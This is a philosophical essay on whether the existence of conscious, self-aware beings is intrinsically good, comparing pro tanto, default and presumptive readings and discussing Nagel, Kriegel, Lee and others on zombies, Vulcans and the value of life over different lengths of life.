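# The Intrinsic Value of Self-Aware Beings: Whether Their Preservation Is Good by Default

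## What it means to say that a self-aware being is good by default

Moral philosophers distinguish things that are good because of what they lead to, such as money or medicine, from things that are good in themselves. Pleasure is the most familiar candidate for the second group, and hedonists hold that nothing else belongs in it. Other philosophers have longer lists, some of which include conscious life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, the American philosopher William Frankena's list begins with "life, consciousness, and activity" and goes on to include health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship and many other things.

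To say that a self-aware being is good by default is to say that the existence of a conscious, self-aware being is good for its own sake, other things equal. On this view, there is some reason to preserve such a being regardless of its usefulness, and perhaps regardless of how well its life goes.

The "perhaps" is the most controversial part of the claim. Most people already accept that a happy being is worth preserving, and a hedonist can explain this by its happiness. The claim is distinctive only when the being's experiences are neutral or somewhat bad on balance. Its meaning then depends on the terms "good", "self-aware", "by default" and "other things equal", each of which has more than one reasonable reading.

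### What kind of good

Something is good for its own sake if its goodness does not come from the goodness of something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for them to have what they need, perhaps because it gives them pleasure. If we keep asking why, we eventually reach something we can only say is good in itself. Those who hold the claim about self-aware beings think the explanation can also end with the fact that such a being exists.

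In 1983, Christine Korsgaard challenged the long-held assumption that whatever is good for its own sake must be good because of its inner nature. Garcia and Braun (2022), in *Reconciling the Deprivation Account with the Final Badness of Death*, explain her point by separating two questions. The first is why a thing is valuable. In the strict sense, its value is intrinsic if it comes from properties the thing has by itself, and extrinsic if it comes from the thing's relations to other things. A person's height is a property she has by itself, whereas being the tallest person from the Netherlands also depends on the heights of other Dutch people. The second question is in what way a thing is valuable. Its value is final if it merits favour as an end, and instrumental if it merits favour only as a means. A stamp may be worth treasuring for its own sake because it is rare, and a wilderness because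 no human has touched it. In both cases the value is final although it depends on a relation.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, add the case of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. One might object that people value the dress only as a means to a connection with someone they admire. They reply that the wish for a connection may explain how people came to value the dress, without making their attitude instrumental.

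Consciousness is a property that a creature has by itself, while being the only creature with a certain history is a relation to everything else. An exact duplicate would therefore reduce a being's value if that value rests on uniqueness, but not if it rests on consciousness. In *Value Theory*, Hurka describes a looser usage on which a state's intrinsic goodness is the share of the world's goodness that belongs to it, whatever that share depends on. He argues that the choice of usage makes no substantive difference. On the looser usage, saying that self-aware beings have intrinsic value means that they have value for their own sake, and it leaves open whether consciousness or uniqueness explains that value.

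The claim also does not require value to exist independently of anyone's valuing. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen distinguish the features that make a thing good from whatever enables those features to make it good. Similarly, a chess move is legal because of the position on the board, but the position makes it legal only because of rules people created. Someone who thinks that all value comes from preferences can still think that people's preferences give value to consciousness as such.

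To find out whether a self-aware being has this sort of value, we could use a thought experiment from the philosopher G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), now known as the isolation test. We imagine the thing existing "in absolute isolation" and judge whether its existence would be good. Moore used the test against hedonism. A hedonist must prefer a world of pleasure alone to a world that has slightly less pleasure but also contains knowledge, love, beauty and moral qualities. Moore thought nobody who considered this clearly could accept it.

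The test for a self-aware being compares an empty universe with one that contains only that being, so no one else can benefit from it. The being must also feel no pleasure or pain, since otherwise we would be judging those feelings. It would be something like a mind that watches a grey field and knows that it is watching. Some people will feel faintly that this universe is better than the empty one, and others will feel little either way.

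There are also reasons to distrust the method. Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of the view that moral considerations change their force with context, criticizes a similar test, applied to reasons, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. He points out that no action can be kind and have no other features, and says that measuring a feature's contribution by imagining it alone is like measuring a footballer's contribution to a win by imagining the match without the other players. Consciousness cannot be imagined alone either, because it is always consciousness of something. The test also cannot detect value that depends on relations, such as the value Diana's dress has because it was hers.

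Roderick Chisholm moved to a gentler version, in which one contemplates a state of affairs without its circumstances or consequences and asks what attitude fits it. This suits the widespread idea that to be intrinsically good is to be worth valuing for one's own sake. The standard counterexample to that idea is an evil demon who will torture you unless you value him for his own sake. The threat gives you a reason to value him, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that he is clearly not intrinsically good. The example works well enough against the definition. But the demon is presumably a self-aware being, so anyone who thinks that such beings always have some value will want to say, more carefully, that there is some good in his existing but his malice far outweighs it.

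What is good for a being, the being's own worth, and the value of the world as a whole are also distinct. Something is good *for* a being if it makes that being's life go better for the one living it. If John is a villain in excellent health, his health is good for him because it serves his interests, but one may still deny that it makes the world any better. A being's worth, or the value *in* it, is what makes it worth caring about in the first place. A man who sits up with a dying friend wants the night to go easily for her because she matters to him, and her mattering is not another benefit she receives. If a castaway is in constant pain and nobody will ever find him, continuing to live is bad for him, but his worth is unchanged. Neither fact settles whether the world as a whole is better with him than without him.

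The claim that a self-aware being is good by default can place the value in the being ("she is valuable") or in the fact that the being exists ("it is good that she exists"). Philosophers disagree about whether both can have value. Garcia and Braun note that Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley, two leading writers on the badness of death, assume that only states of affairs have final value, which would exclude objects such as the dress and the stamp. The choice affects what a defender can infer. If the value is in the fact that a self-aware being exists, two such facts seem better than one, and the claim starts to support creating new beings as well as preserving existing ones. If the value is in the being, the natural response is to cherish and protect it, as people treasure Diana's dress without thinking there should be more like it.

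### What kind of mind

"Conscious" and "self-aware" cover at least three capacities. *Phenomenal consciousness* means that there is something it is like to be the creature. An animal would have it even if its whole inner life were a patch of blue that slowly brightened and darkened, and neither shade felt better to it than the other. *Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as the pain a mouse feels when it burns its paw. *Self-awareness* is awareness of oneself as oneself. A woman who dreads the coming year as she waits for a scan result has a rich form of it, since she thinks of herself as someone who will still be there in a year. Self-awareness comes in degrees, and even a bare sense of where one's own body ends counts as a form of it.

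We can imagine these existing separately. The animal with the blue patch is conscious but not sentient. We can also imagine a mind that knows itself, remembers its past and foresees its future, but has never found anything pleasant or unpleasant. This is about the clearest case for distinguishing hedonism from the claim, because hedonists have to say that the mind's existence adds no value in itself, while defenders of the claim say that it adds some.

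It is less clear which capacity makes a being good by default. On Thomas Nagel's view that experience itself is positive, whatever its contents, both the animal with the blue patch and the woman waiting for her scan have this value. If only self-awareness matters, the animal has none, and the mouse has some only to the degree that it has a sense of itself.

### What "by default" could mean

On the simplest reading, a self-aware being's existence is a *pro tanto* good (Latin for "to that extent"), meaning that it always adds some value, though other things may outweigh it. This reading follows W. D. Ross's 1930 theory of duty, in which breaking a promise always counts against an action, even when the action is right overall because it saves someone's life. Likewise, a self-aware being's existence always adds value, even when its suffering is so great that it would have been better overall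 if the being had never existed.

Dancy thinks that many considerations count as reasons by default but can lose their force entirely. Some features, he writes in a remark quoted in *Turning on Default Reasons* (McKeever and Ridge 2007), "come switched on already, as it were", though other features can switch them off. For example, the fact that you would enjoy something normally counts in favour of doing it, but a torturer's enjoyment doesn't count at all, rather than counting a little and being outweighed by the victim's pain. In *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002), Garrett Cullity defends the same structure, describing considerations that are pro tanto reasons unless something undermines them. He distinguishes these from *prima facie* reasons, which look like reasons at first but may turn out never to have been any. On this default reading, a self-aware being's existence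 adds value unless some further condition, such as severe suffering, switches that value off.

McKeever and Ridge doubt that "default" adds anything here. For Dancy, a default consideration counts without a helping condition, while other considerations need one. Suppose that pain counts against an action except when it is part of an athletic achievement or a deserved punishment. We can describe those two cases as conditions that defeat the force of pain, or we can equally say that pain counts only if a helping condition holds, namely that it is neither part of an athletic achievement nor deserved. Both descriptions fit the same facts, so every consideration that can be defeated also needs a helping condition. The only contrast left is between considerations that always count and considerations that sometimes do not.

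If the objection is right, "a self-aware being is good unless it suffers badly" and "a self-aware being is good provided that it does not suffer badly" are the same claim. The defender then loses the asymmetry that the word "default" suggests, in which such a being's goodness needs no explanation and only its absence does. The view still differs from the pro tanto reading, because that difference depends only on whether the being's value is constant or can vanish.

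The remaining reading treats "good by default" as a *presumption*, a rule for acting before all the facts are in. As Edna Ullmann-Margalit described it in 1983, someone following a presumption who knows one fact proceeds as if another were true until they have sufficient reason to think it is not. *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey 2025) sets out this rule and her two-step way of justifying a presumption. The first step is to show that someone needs to act although deliberation has reached no conclusion. The second is to show why the presumption should point one way rather than the other, since a presumption of guilt would break a jury's deadlock just as well as a presumption of innocence. This second step considers both probabilities and how bad each possible mistake would be compared with the others.

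English law has a very similar presumption. In *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered when doctors may withhold treatment from patients who cannot decide for themselves. It started from a strong presumption that staying alive is in a person's best interests, but added that this "is not absolute" and that those deciding must look at the particular patient's welfare in the widest sense. The court's presumption concerns value *for* the patient. A presumption about self-aware beings in general would be that any self-aware creature should be treated as worth preserving until there is evidence to the contrary.

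Someone could accept that rule and think that existence as such has no value whatever. Most lives may be good on balance, and ending one by mistake is irreversible, and those two considerations would be enough. (Cullity's own name for his default reasons is "presumptive reasons", which is unlucky, because they have nothing to do with ignorance. The torturer's enjoyment gives him no reason to go on even if nobody ever finds out about it.)

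### A worked case

A numerical example shows the differences. Suppose a self-aware being's existence adds 5 units of value and its nonexistence counts as zero. Over the time in question, Ana's good and bad experiences total −3, and Bo's total −20. For the default reading, suppose also that suffering removes the value of existence whenever experiences are bad on balance. Whether Ana or Bo exists affects nobody else.

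| Reading | Ana (experiences −3) | Bo (experiences −20) |
|---|---|---|
| Pro tanto good | 5 − 3 = +2 | 5 − 20 = −15 |
| Default good | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 − 20 = −20 |
| Presumption, total unknown | preserve | preserve |
| Presumption, total known | lapses, no verdict | lapses, no verdict |

The three readings have different implications for Ana. If her existence is a pro tanto good, her continued existence is better than its end by 2. If it is a default good, her continued existence is worse by 3. Under the presumption, we preserve her as long as we don't know how her life is going, but the presumption no longer applies once we know about the −3. Anyone who relied on it then needs a view about value, and could adopt either of the other two readings.

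Bo's continuing is bad on both value readings, but they differ on how bad, and the difference can matter. Suppose the only way to spare Bo his −20 would deprive other people of 17 units of value. Going by totals alone, sparing him would be a net loss if his existence is a pro tanto good, since only 15 units would be gained, and a net gain if it is a default good, since all 20 would be.

Each reading has a difficulty. On the default reading, a being's value drops abruptly when its experiences become bad overall. A being whose experiences total +1 has a value of 6, while one whose experiences total −1 has a value of −1, so a slight worsening of experience lowers its value by 7. The value of existence could instead fade gradually as suffering grows, but then we would need to explain how fast it fades and why.

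The pro tanto reading is straightforward, except that it doesn't specify whether the 5 is good for Ana or only for the world. If existing is good *for Ana*, her life is worth living despite her experiences, with a net value to her of 2. If the 5 is good only for the world, her life is bad for her by 3, yet the world is better with her in it. Preserving her would then mean keeping her in a life that is bad for her for the sake of a good that doesn't benefit her. Many people who find the claim attractive have the first case in mind, but the total is 2 in both.

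The sums also assume that the value of a whole equals the total value of its parts. Moore denied this. He held that a part keeps the same intrinsic value wherever it occurs, but that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism* (Fletcher, 2010) gives a case where A takes pleasure in believing that B admires him. The pleasure is worth 5, B's real admiration 5, B's indifference 0 and B's loathing −5. A follower of Moore can keep these values fixed and still say that the pleasure and admiration together are worth 20, the pleasure and indifference 3, and the pleasure and loathing −10. Dancy would let the value of the pleasure itself change, from 5 when B admires A to −5 when B loathes him.

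The same approach works for Ana. If her existence keeps its value of 5, her experiences are worth −3, and the combination of the two adds a further −5, the total is −3, the same as on the default reading. So we cannot tell from the total whether suffering removed the value of her existence or left it in place as part of a worse whole.

Campbell Brown, in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007), prefers Moore's way of counting value because it does not multiply values needlessly. Fletcher replies that it is no simpler, because it instead multiplies the things that have value, one for every context. The two accounts do seem equally simple. Fletcher also thinks that Dancy stays closer to the judgements people make, and his argument is stronger here, since it does seem to be the same pleasure that is worse when B loathes A. Ordinary judgement is less help in Ana's case, because some people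 who think it would be better if her life ended soon would still say that something of value is lost when she dies, and others would not.

### Other things equal

"Other things equal" means that we compare two situations in which the only difference that matters is whether the being exists. The effects on other people and the total food, care and attention used must be the same in both. The being's own experiences cannot be the same, because it has none in the situation where it doesn't exist. The fair comparison is therefore between no being and a being whose experiences have a net value of zero.

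The usual explanation of why death is bad for the one who dies, called the deprivation account, is that it takes away good things she would otherwise have had. Garcia and Braun describe the calculation as a comparison between the life a person actually has and the life she would have had in the nearest situation where she does not die then. If her remaining years would have been perfectly neutral, a hedonist who accepts this account finds nothing bad for her in dying now. Other philosophers hold that death is bad partly because it ends someone's life, consciousness or personhood, whatever else it takes away. Anyone who holds that self-aware beings are good by default agrees with them at least that something good is lost when she dies.

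A principle with an "other things equal" clause may seem as empty as "good, except when it isn't." Richard Holton, in his half of Cullity and Holton, argues that such clauses need not be trivial and can help justify moral conclusions. Whether this one does depends on the reading. On the pro tanto reading, the clause only isolates the contribution of existence, which is there whether or not other things are equal. On the default reading, it must also rule out whatever would switch the value off, so a defender must list those conditions in advance. A defender who instead adds an exception for each hard case is no longer making a claim that any case could count against.

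The absence of exceptions is also not part of what is good. Dancy argues that the fact that nobody forced me to make a promise helps the promise count, but is not itself a reason to keep it. Likewise, if severe suffering would remove the value of Ana's existence, the absence of such suffering lets her existence count, but it need not be a further good.

### From value to what one may do

Even if all this were settled and Ana's existence had a value of +2, it would not follow that anyone must keep her alive. Hurka divides ethics into the theory of the good, which concerns whether states of affairs are good or bad, and the theory of the right, which concerns whether actions are right or wrong. The theory of the good applies far more widely. If a self-aware creature came into being by an accident nobody could have foreseen, that might be good, but no one would have acted rightly in bringing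 it about.

Consequentialists hold that one ought always to do whatever has the best outcome, so for them one ought to choose an option that scores +2 unless some alternative does better. Most other moral theories recognise a duty to bring about good outcomes but limit it. For example, it may be wrong to kill one innocent person even to save five. Hurka notes that some of those who accept this limit derive it from the value of life itself. They hold that if life has intrinsic value, there is a duty to promote and preserve it, and a separate, stronger duty not to destroy it. On such a view, Bo's −15 may be a reason to ease his suffering or to stop prolonging his life, but it does not permit anyone to kill him.

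Consent can also determine what doctors may do, whatever the totals are. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of English law, the patient's consent is generally what makes invasive treatment lawful, and a patient may refuse a treatment but cannot order a doctor to give one. If Ana understands her situation and refuses the operation that would keep her alive, her doctors may not operate, whether her continued existence is worth +2 or −3.

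## Whether consciousness or life is good in itself

The example of Ana and Bo assumed that each gained 5 units from existing. Thomas Nagel's *Death* (1970) makes the best-known case for a number above zero. Nagel says people widely regard perception, desire, activity and thought, which are very general parts of human life, as great benefits, even though they make misery possible as well as happiness. If we take away everything in a person's experience that makes her life better and everything that makes it worse, he argues, what remains is "not merely neutral: it is emphatically positive". On this view, a life can be worth living even when the bad in it exceeds the good, because experience itself adds value, apart from anything it leads to.

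Nagel considers the value of a life to the person living it, leaving aside its value to others and the world. He also excludes mere organic survival, because he thinks almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling now into a coma that ends in death twenty years later. In his view, conscious life is a good that grows with time, so Bach had more of it than Schubert because he lived longer. Interruptions matter little, since someone frozen for three hundred years and then revived would lose friends and familiar surroundings but keep the basic advantage of continuing to live.

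It isn't entirely clear what remains after the subtraction. It might be bare experience, like that of a mind watching a grey field, which is what the phrase "experience itself" suggests. But the list he starts from suggests that perceiving, wanting, acting and thinking remain too. A reader who finds the passage convincing may well be picturing the ordinary mental life of a human being, and would have to take a further step to say that the grey field is also emphatically positive.

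In *The value of life, Part II*, a lecture from his Yale course on death, Shelly Kagan compares life to a container. On the neutral container theory, a life is worth exactly what its pleasant and painful contents are worth. On the valuable container theory, being alive adds some value of its own to that of the contents. In the extreme version, which he calls "fantastic", being alive is worth so much that no contents, however terrible, could make a life bad overall. Scoring Ana's existence at a constant 5 is a modest version of the valuable container theory.

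A conscious life may not be a container separate from the experiences in it. Uriah Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, doubts that it is anything more than the stream of those experiences. If he is right, asking whether the container has value amounts to asking whether each experience has some value just because it is an experience. The questions about life and about consciousness are then much the same, at least for those who think that all and only conscious beings have lives that can go well or badly for them.

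### The zombie offer

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves and functions exactly as we do but has no conscious experience. William Seager imagines the devil offering to make you the richest and most successful person on the planet if you agree to become a zombie. He thinks that accepting would be "tantamount to death". Seager endorses arguments by Charles Siewert, who wrote in 1998 that a life without consciousness seems little or no better than death. Both conclude that consciousness is valuable for its own sake.

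Kriegel imagines a variation in which God tells you that in 24 hours you will become a zombie who will live for 900 years and achieve many of your goals. The devil then threatens to destroy the zombie after a week or two and replace it with a perfect replica. God's news would probably dismay you, but the devil's threat would leave you quite unmoved. Once you are a zombie, nothing that happens to you seems to matter for your sake.

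Andrew Lee (2018), in *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?*, accepts that some experiences are valuable for their own sake but denies that this makes consciousness itself good. Anyone who takes the devil's offer gives up all pleasure, all experience of beauty and all felt love, and the value of those things can explain why the bargain is terrible. Siewert and Seager treat a general property as good whenever some of its instances are good. By that standard existence is good too, since some ways of existing are, and a disputed thesis becomes trivially true. Worse, the same standard makes consciousness bad in itself, because agony is also an instance of consciousness. Lee imagines a philosopher in Hell, where every life is unending pain, fear and failure. She might well envy zombies and conclude, by reasoning no worse than Seager's, that consciousness is intrinsically bad.

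Part of this dispute is about words. Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness*, asks us to suppose that fish and birds are the only valuable animals. Animals would then be valuable in the sense that some kinds are, but not in the sense that being an animal makes something valuable. Siewert and Seager show at most that some kinds of experience are valuable. But if a self-aware being is good by default because it is conscious, consciousness as such must be valuable.

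Someone who thinks consciousness is good in itself could look for a reason to favour the good instances over the bad ones. Some philosophers think achievement is good in itself, even though rescuing a cat and murdering it are both achievements, and perhaps consciousness is similar. Lee answers that anyone puzzled about how consciousness could be good in itself will be just as puzzled about achievement. He is also unpersuaded by the thought that consciousness is marvellous, or that there would be no points of view without it. Light is marvellous too, and we could see nothing without it, but we don't conclude that it is intrinsically valuable.

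Sinem Elkatip Hatipoğlu (2023), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Consciousness*, finds this comparison too literal, because a world without consciousness is unexperienced rather than dark. She also accuses Lee of equivocating between consciousness and its instances. As she reconstructs his argument, if consciousness were intrinsically valuable, every instance of it would be valuable, but pain isn't valuable. That premise isn't really Lee's, since he allows from the start that being conscious might add value to a pain and that the pain's badness might outweigh that value.

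Elkatip Hatipoğlu takes her example from the Norwegian film *The Bothersome Man*, in which Andreas finds himself in a city where life goes on as normal but nobody experiences anything. He throws himself in front of a train and feels no pain. When he finally smells a pie, he risks his life to find where the smell comes from. Elkatip Hatipoğlu thinks he would have done the same for rotten eggs, because he wants some experience and hardly cares which. But Andreas remembers having experiences and longs for them, so even rotten eggs would satisfy a desire and relieve a frustration that a true zombie would not feel. A hedonist can explain the value of the smell by that relief. She concludes only that if consciousness has intrinsic value, it lies in our acquaintance with our own mental states, and she leaves open whether that acquaintance is valuable.

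### Brightness, pain and quantity

Lee refines the isolation test to assess consciousness itself. He compares pairs of worlds that each contain one creature and are as alike as possible, except that only one of the two creatures is conscious.

In one imagined world, a creature experiences only a slight brightness, while in another its counterpart spends its whole existence in dreamless sleep. Lee finds it hard to see why the first world would be better. He warns against confusing a preference with a judgement of value, since many people would prefer a universe full of light to a dark one without thinking that light is good in itself. He also suggests replacing the brightness with a low rumble, a salty taste or a bare touch. If our verdict changes, we were judging the brightness rather than consciousness. Elkatip Hatipoğlu makes the fair point that, conversely, someone might judge a conscious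 world to be better and still not prefer it.

Lee next imagines the creature in pain. Anyone who thinks consciousness is good can increase the pain until the two worlds seem equally good, and the pain at that point measures the value of consciousness. If the worlds balance when the creature has a permanent migraine, then being conscious is as good as that migraine is bad. Nagel would have to set the level high, but Lee cannot believe that any level above zero is right. Few people would say that, other things equal, it is better to be conscious during a root canal, and the case for consciousness would look even weaker if the root canal lasted a lifetime. Lee deliberately gives his creature none of the things that might make it better for a patient in pain to stay awake, such as memories, company and interesting thoughts.

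People sometimes choose pain over a lack of stimulation. Elkatip Hatipoğlu cites an experiment in which people watching a monotonous film gave themselves electric shocks. But boredom is unpleasant too, so they were exchanging one bad experience for another, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether pain is better than no experience.

A defender could also claim only a very small value, which the faintest pain would outweigh. Lee thinks this is more plausible than a large value but makes the question less important than it seemed.

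The version Lee finds most attractive makes the value depend on how much consciousness a creature has. A fly would have little, so a slight pain might outweigh its value, while a human being would have enough to outweigh considerable pain. This requires a way to measure quantities of consciousness, and many philosophers doubt that there is one. Lee mentions counting the elementary experiences that make up a total experience, or the dimensions along which an experience can vary. Even with a measure, a defender of this view has to say whether any pain is so bad that no quantity of consciousness could outweigh it. If not, terrible suffering with no pleasure to offset it could be better than no experience at all. If so, the value of consciousness must level off as the quantity rises.

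### Choosing an unpleasant life

Kriegel argues for the positive view with richer cases. In his 2019 paper, he asks you to choose between a procedure that will make you a zombie overnight and a life with considerably more frustration and pain than pleasure and satisfaction. He expects most people to choose the unpleasant life without difficulty, as long as the pain is not overwhelming, and he infers that we value being conscious regardless of how pleasant it is. In the version in his later paper, the future is only slightly more unpleasant than pleasant.

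He also uses what David Chalmers calls Vulcans, creatures that have experiences but never find any of them pleasant or unpleasant. Suppose God tells you that you will become a zombie, then relents and offers to make you a Vulcan instead. You will still smell freshly ground coffee, remember the first panda you saw and suddenly realise the solution to a problem, but you will enjoy none of it. Kriegel thinks this would feel like having a death sentence commuted, whereas a hedonist has to regard the reprieve as worthless. He admits that we may be failing to imagine how little anything would matter to us without feelings. Still, he sees nothing in the definition of a Vulcan that stops it from caring about its own life, because caring need not feel good or bad.

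These cases are persuasive against hedonism but much less persuasive as evidence that bare consciousness has value. Someone whose moods are mostly bad can still love her children, understand what she reads and do worthwhile work, and as a zombie she would lose at least the experience of all this. A Vulcan still remembers and understands. People who think that knowledge and friendship are good for us can therefore make the same choices as Kriegel while giving the grey field a value of zero. Lee has also suggested that when people say a bad life is worth living, the lives they have in mind may not be bad on balance. If so, they can keep their views about which lives are worth living and need only change how they add up the good and bad in them.

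### Why nothing is good for a zombie

Kriegel's larger question is why a zombie's life can't be good or bad for the zombie. He considers five explanations, and only some of them imply that consciousness is valuable in itself.

A hedonist can say that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect how well a life goes and that zombies have none. That conflicts with the choices just described. It also implies that if Shakespeare and a contented Sisyphus feel equally fulfilled, their lives are equally good, although one wrote great plays and the other pushed a rock. If all experiences count, pleasant or not, we can explain why becoming a Vulcan is better than becoming a zombie. The positive view fits most naturally with this account, but the account has an awkward result. Kriegel would choose 900 years of bliss over an eternity as a Vulcan without hesitation. Yet if each stretch of the Vulcan's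 experience adds the same value, the eternity must eventually be worth more.

Two of Kriegel's explanations combine experiences with things outside them. Suppose that Shakespeare's enjoyment of writing a play is worth 10 by itself, that the play is worth nothing to him unless he experiences it, and that the two together are worth 18. A follower of Moore can assign the extra 8 to the whole. Kriegel finds this mysterious, because the 8 plainly has something to do with the quality of the play, yet the play's own value stays at zero. He prefers to say that the play itself becomes worth 8 once its author experiences it. He concedes that experience must then somehow unlock a dormant value in things. Gwen Bradford asks why, if something about great plays explains why they improve a life when experienced, they don't improve a zombie's life as well.

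The last of the five explanations is that life can go well or badly only for a conscious being. It concerns who can have welfare, not what welfare consists of. It captures a distinction that the other explanations seem at first to miss. Someone whose good and bad experiences cancel out exactly has a welfare level of zero, while a zombie or a corkscrew has no welfare level at all. Kriegel suspects that this explanation depends on one of the others, because we naturally decide who can have welfare by asking who can have the things that make a life good.

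Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, thinks that consciousness by itself makes a being someone for whom things can go well or badly, but is not one of the things that make them go well. He considers a creature called Zero, which can only ever experience grey and can have no desires or knowledge. Its welfare is zero in the way that a photon's electric charge is zero, whereas the number three has no charge at all. Zero's life is worse than a life in paradise and better than one in hell, so it makes sense to place it on the scale of welfare.

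If that is right, we can explain why becoming a zombie is so horrifying without supposing that consciousness is good in itself. Someone who accepts the devil's offer loses every good experience she would have had, and nothing could be good for her afterwards. Her loss is horrifying whether or not consciousness is good in itself, so we cannot use the offer to settle the question.

One can also reject the intuition altogether. Bradford (2023) argues in *Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity* that without a compelling rationale we aren't entitled to assume that only conscious beings can have welfare. Neil Levy (2024) argues similarly about moral value in *Consciousness Ain't All That*. He thinks it may depend on how a mind functions, with consciousness contributing relatively little. Kriegel doesn't see the appeal of rejecting the intuition. When Bradford told him that she would much rather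 become a zombie who finishes her projects than die, he replied that she values the finished projects, which a colleague could complete just as well.

### How much value life adds as it gets longer

If life itself is good, a longer life presumably contains more of that good, or at least not less. Lee uses this premise in *The Neutrality of Life* (2022) to argue against the view that life itself is good. He treats a life's total value for the one who lives it as the value of its contents plus the value of life itself, and he counts a life as worth living if that total is above zero.

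People who think that life itself is good generally believe that some lives of normal length are worth living even though their contents are bad on balance. Suppose the worst such life lasts 73 years, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth in 2020, and its contents are worth slightly more than −74. Life itself must then contribute 74 to bring the total just above zero. How much does it contribute to lives of other lengths?

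The obvious answer is that it adds the same amount every year, here slightly more than 1. This fits Nagel's remark about Bach and Schubert. But it also implies that an endless life of neutral grey experiences, with no pleasure, desire, knowledge or friendship, is better than 73 years in paradise, because its total value is infinite. Lee takes this to be plainly false. The same problem arises for long but finite lives. If paradise contains 100 units of good things a year, 73 years there total 7,374 units, and a grey life overtakes that in a little under 7,300 years.

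A defender may answer that every good that accumulates has this problem. Roger Crisp points out that hedonists face it too, since their view implies that a long enough life of small, simple pleasures, such as an oyster might have, would be better than an excellent human life. Lee replies that nearly everyone accepts that pleasure is good, whereas the value of life itself is controversial, so here we can solve the puzzle by denying that the empty life has any value. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument strongest for those who were already unsure. Someone who is as confident that consciousness is good as other people are that pleasure is good has the same reason to keep that belief despite the puzzle.

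Suppose instead that every life gets the same 74 units, whatever its length. The empty life is then worth 74, far less than paradise. But a life that lasts one minute also gets 74, so it is worth living even if its contents are worth just above −74. That minute contains as much badness as the whole 73-year life, so its average quality is about 38 million times worse. Lee concludes that this result is no better than the first. The fixed amount would also give no reason to preserve anyone, because a person receives all 74 units at the start and gains no more by staying alive.

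The remaining option is for life to keep adding value at a declining rate, so that the total approaches a ceiling. In the formula Lee uses, life itself adds *c* × *t* / (*t* + *n*) over *t* years, where *c* is the ceiling and *n* is the number of years it takes to get halfway there. If *c* is 148 and *n* is 73, life itself adds 148 × 73/146 = 74 over 73 years, 148/74 = 2 over one year, and 148 over an endless life. The good life below has contents exactly as good as the bad life's contents are bad.

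| Life | Length | From life itself | From contents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless empty life | endless | 148 | 0 | 148 |
| Good life | 73 years | 74 | just under 74 | just under 148 |
| Worst long life worth living | 73 years | 74 | just above −74 | just above 0 |
| Worst one-year life worth living | 1 year | 2 | just above −2 | just above 0 |

The endless grey life counts as slightly better than the good human one. A one-year life at about −2 a year also counts as worth living, though it is nearly twice as bad per year as the worst long life that is still worth living. Lee finds both results unacceptable.

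Changing *n* improves one result and makes the other worse. Suppose the contribution over 73 years stays fixed at 74. If *n* is 10, the ceiling falls to about 84, so the empty life drops far behind the good life. But a single year then contributes about 7.6, enough to offset a year more than seven times as bad as a year of the long life. If *n* is 730, the one-year life can be only slightly worse per year than the long one, but the ceiling rises to 814 and the empty life is far ahead. Lee thinks an S-shaped curve would only bring back versions of the same problems.

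How absurd these results are depends on how bad a life the defender wanted to count as worth living. Lee calls the one-year life "Short Hell", but if the long life is only mildly unhappy, a year that is twice as bad may still be fairly mild, and the good life that ranks just below the grey one is only mildly happy. An excellent life with contents worth 10 a year would total 804 and rank well above the grey one. The argument is much more damaging to Nagel's view, on which life is worth living even when bad experiences are plentiful. If the long life is miserable, the good life that mirrors it is wonderful, and it is much harder to believe that an endless grey life would be better.

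The ceiling needs a justification too. Kriegel, who considers the same kind of ceiling for his immortal Vulcan, points out that a Vulcan never gets bored, so it is unclear why its later experiences should be worth less than its earlier ones. Lee adds a life that lasts 100,000 years and is slightly better per year than the worst 73-year life worth living, though still bad. Its contents might be worth −100,000, and life itself can add at most 148. So it is not worth living, although it is longer and better per year than the 73-year life, which is worth living.

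The ceiling has a consequence for preservation that is at least as serious. Suppose that the unhappiness in the worst acceptable life is spread evenly, at just over 1 unit a year. Until the age of thirty, life itself adds more each year than the unhappiness takes away, and the running total climbs to about 13. After that it adds less, and the total falls back to zero by 73. The life as a whole is just worth living, but every year after thirty makes it worse for the person. This implies that a mildly unhappy person of fifty is not worth preserving for her own sake.

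### Ways of keeping the value

The value of life might depend on variety rather than length, and both the grey life and the short hell have little variety. Lee responds by imagining a life of varied but uniformly bad experiences, including hunger, anxiety, disgust, nausea and itching. On this view, the variety could make such a life worth living if each experience were mild enough, but Lee thinks it obviously isn't worth living. The same objection applies to any other measure that bad experiences can increase.

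A defender could avoid the recipe by saying that the value of life grows only with the good things in it. The grey life and the short hell would then get no value from life itself, while an unhappy life with many good moments could still get enough to be worth living. The defender wants all of these verdicts, but Lee objects that life itself no longer contributes anything. If someone said that belief is valuable, but only when it amounts to knowledge, we would conclude that she values knowledge. Similarly, if the value of life depends entirely on love, pleasure and understanding, it seems to be just extra value assigned to those goods. It gives us no reason to preserve a self-aware being whose life contains none of them.

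We might also rank lives differently, for instance by average value per year instead of by total value. The endless grey life then ranks below the good one, as it should. But one minute slightly more blissful than paradise also ranks above 73 years of paradise. Lee also considers a compromise that works like a total for short lives and like an average for long ones. On that ranking, adding a few bad years to a life can be better than adding many good ones.

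A defender could reply that the value of life and the value of its contents are incomparable. That would block the argument, but the defender could then no longer say that the value of life ever outweighs unhappiness, which was the original point. The claim of incomparability is also implausible. If a creature would feel nothing but excruciating pain for as long as it existed, we could still compare being conscious with being unconscious for that creature.

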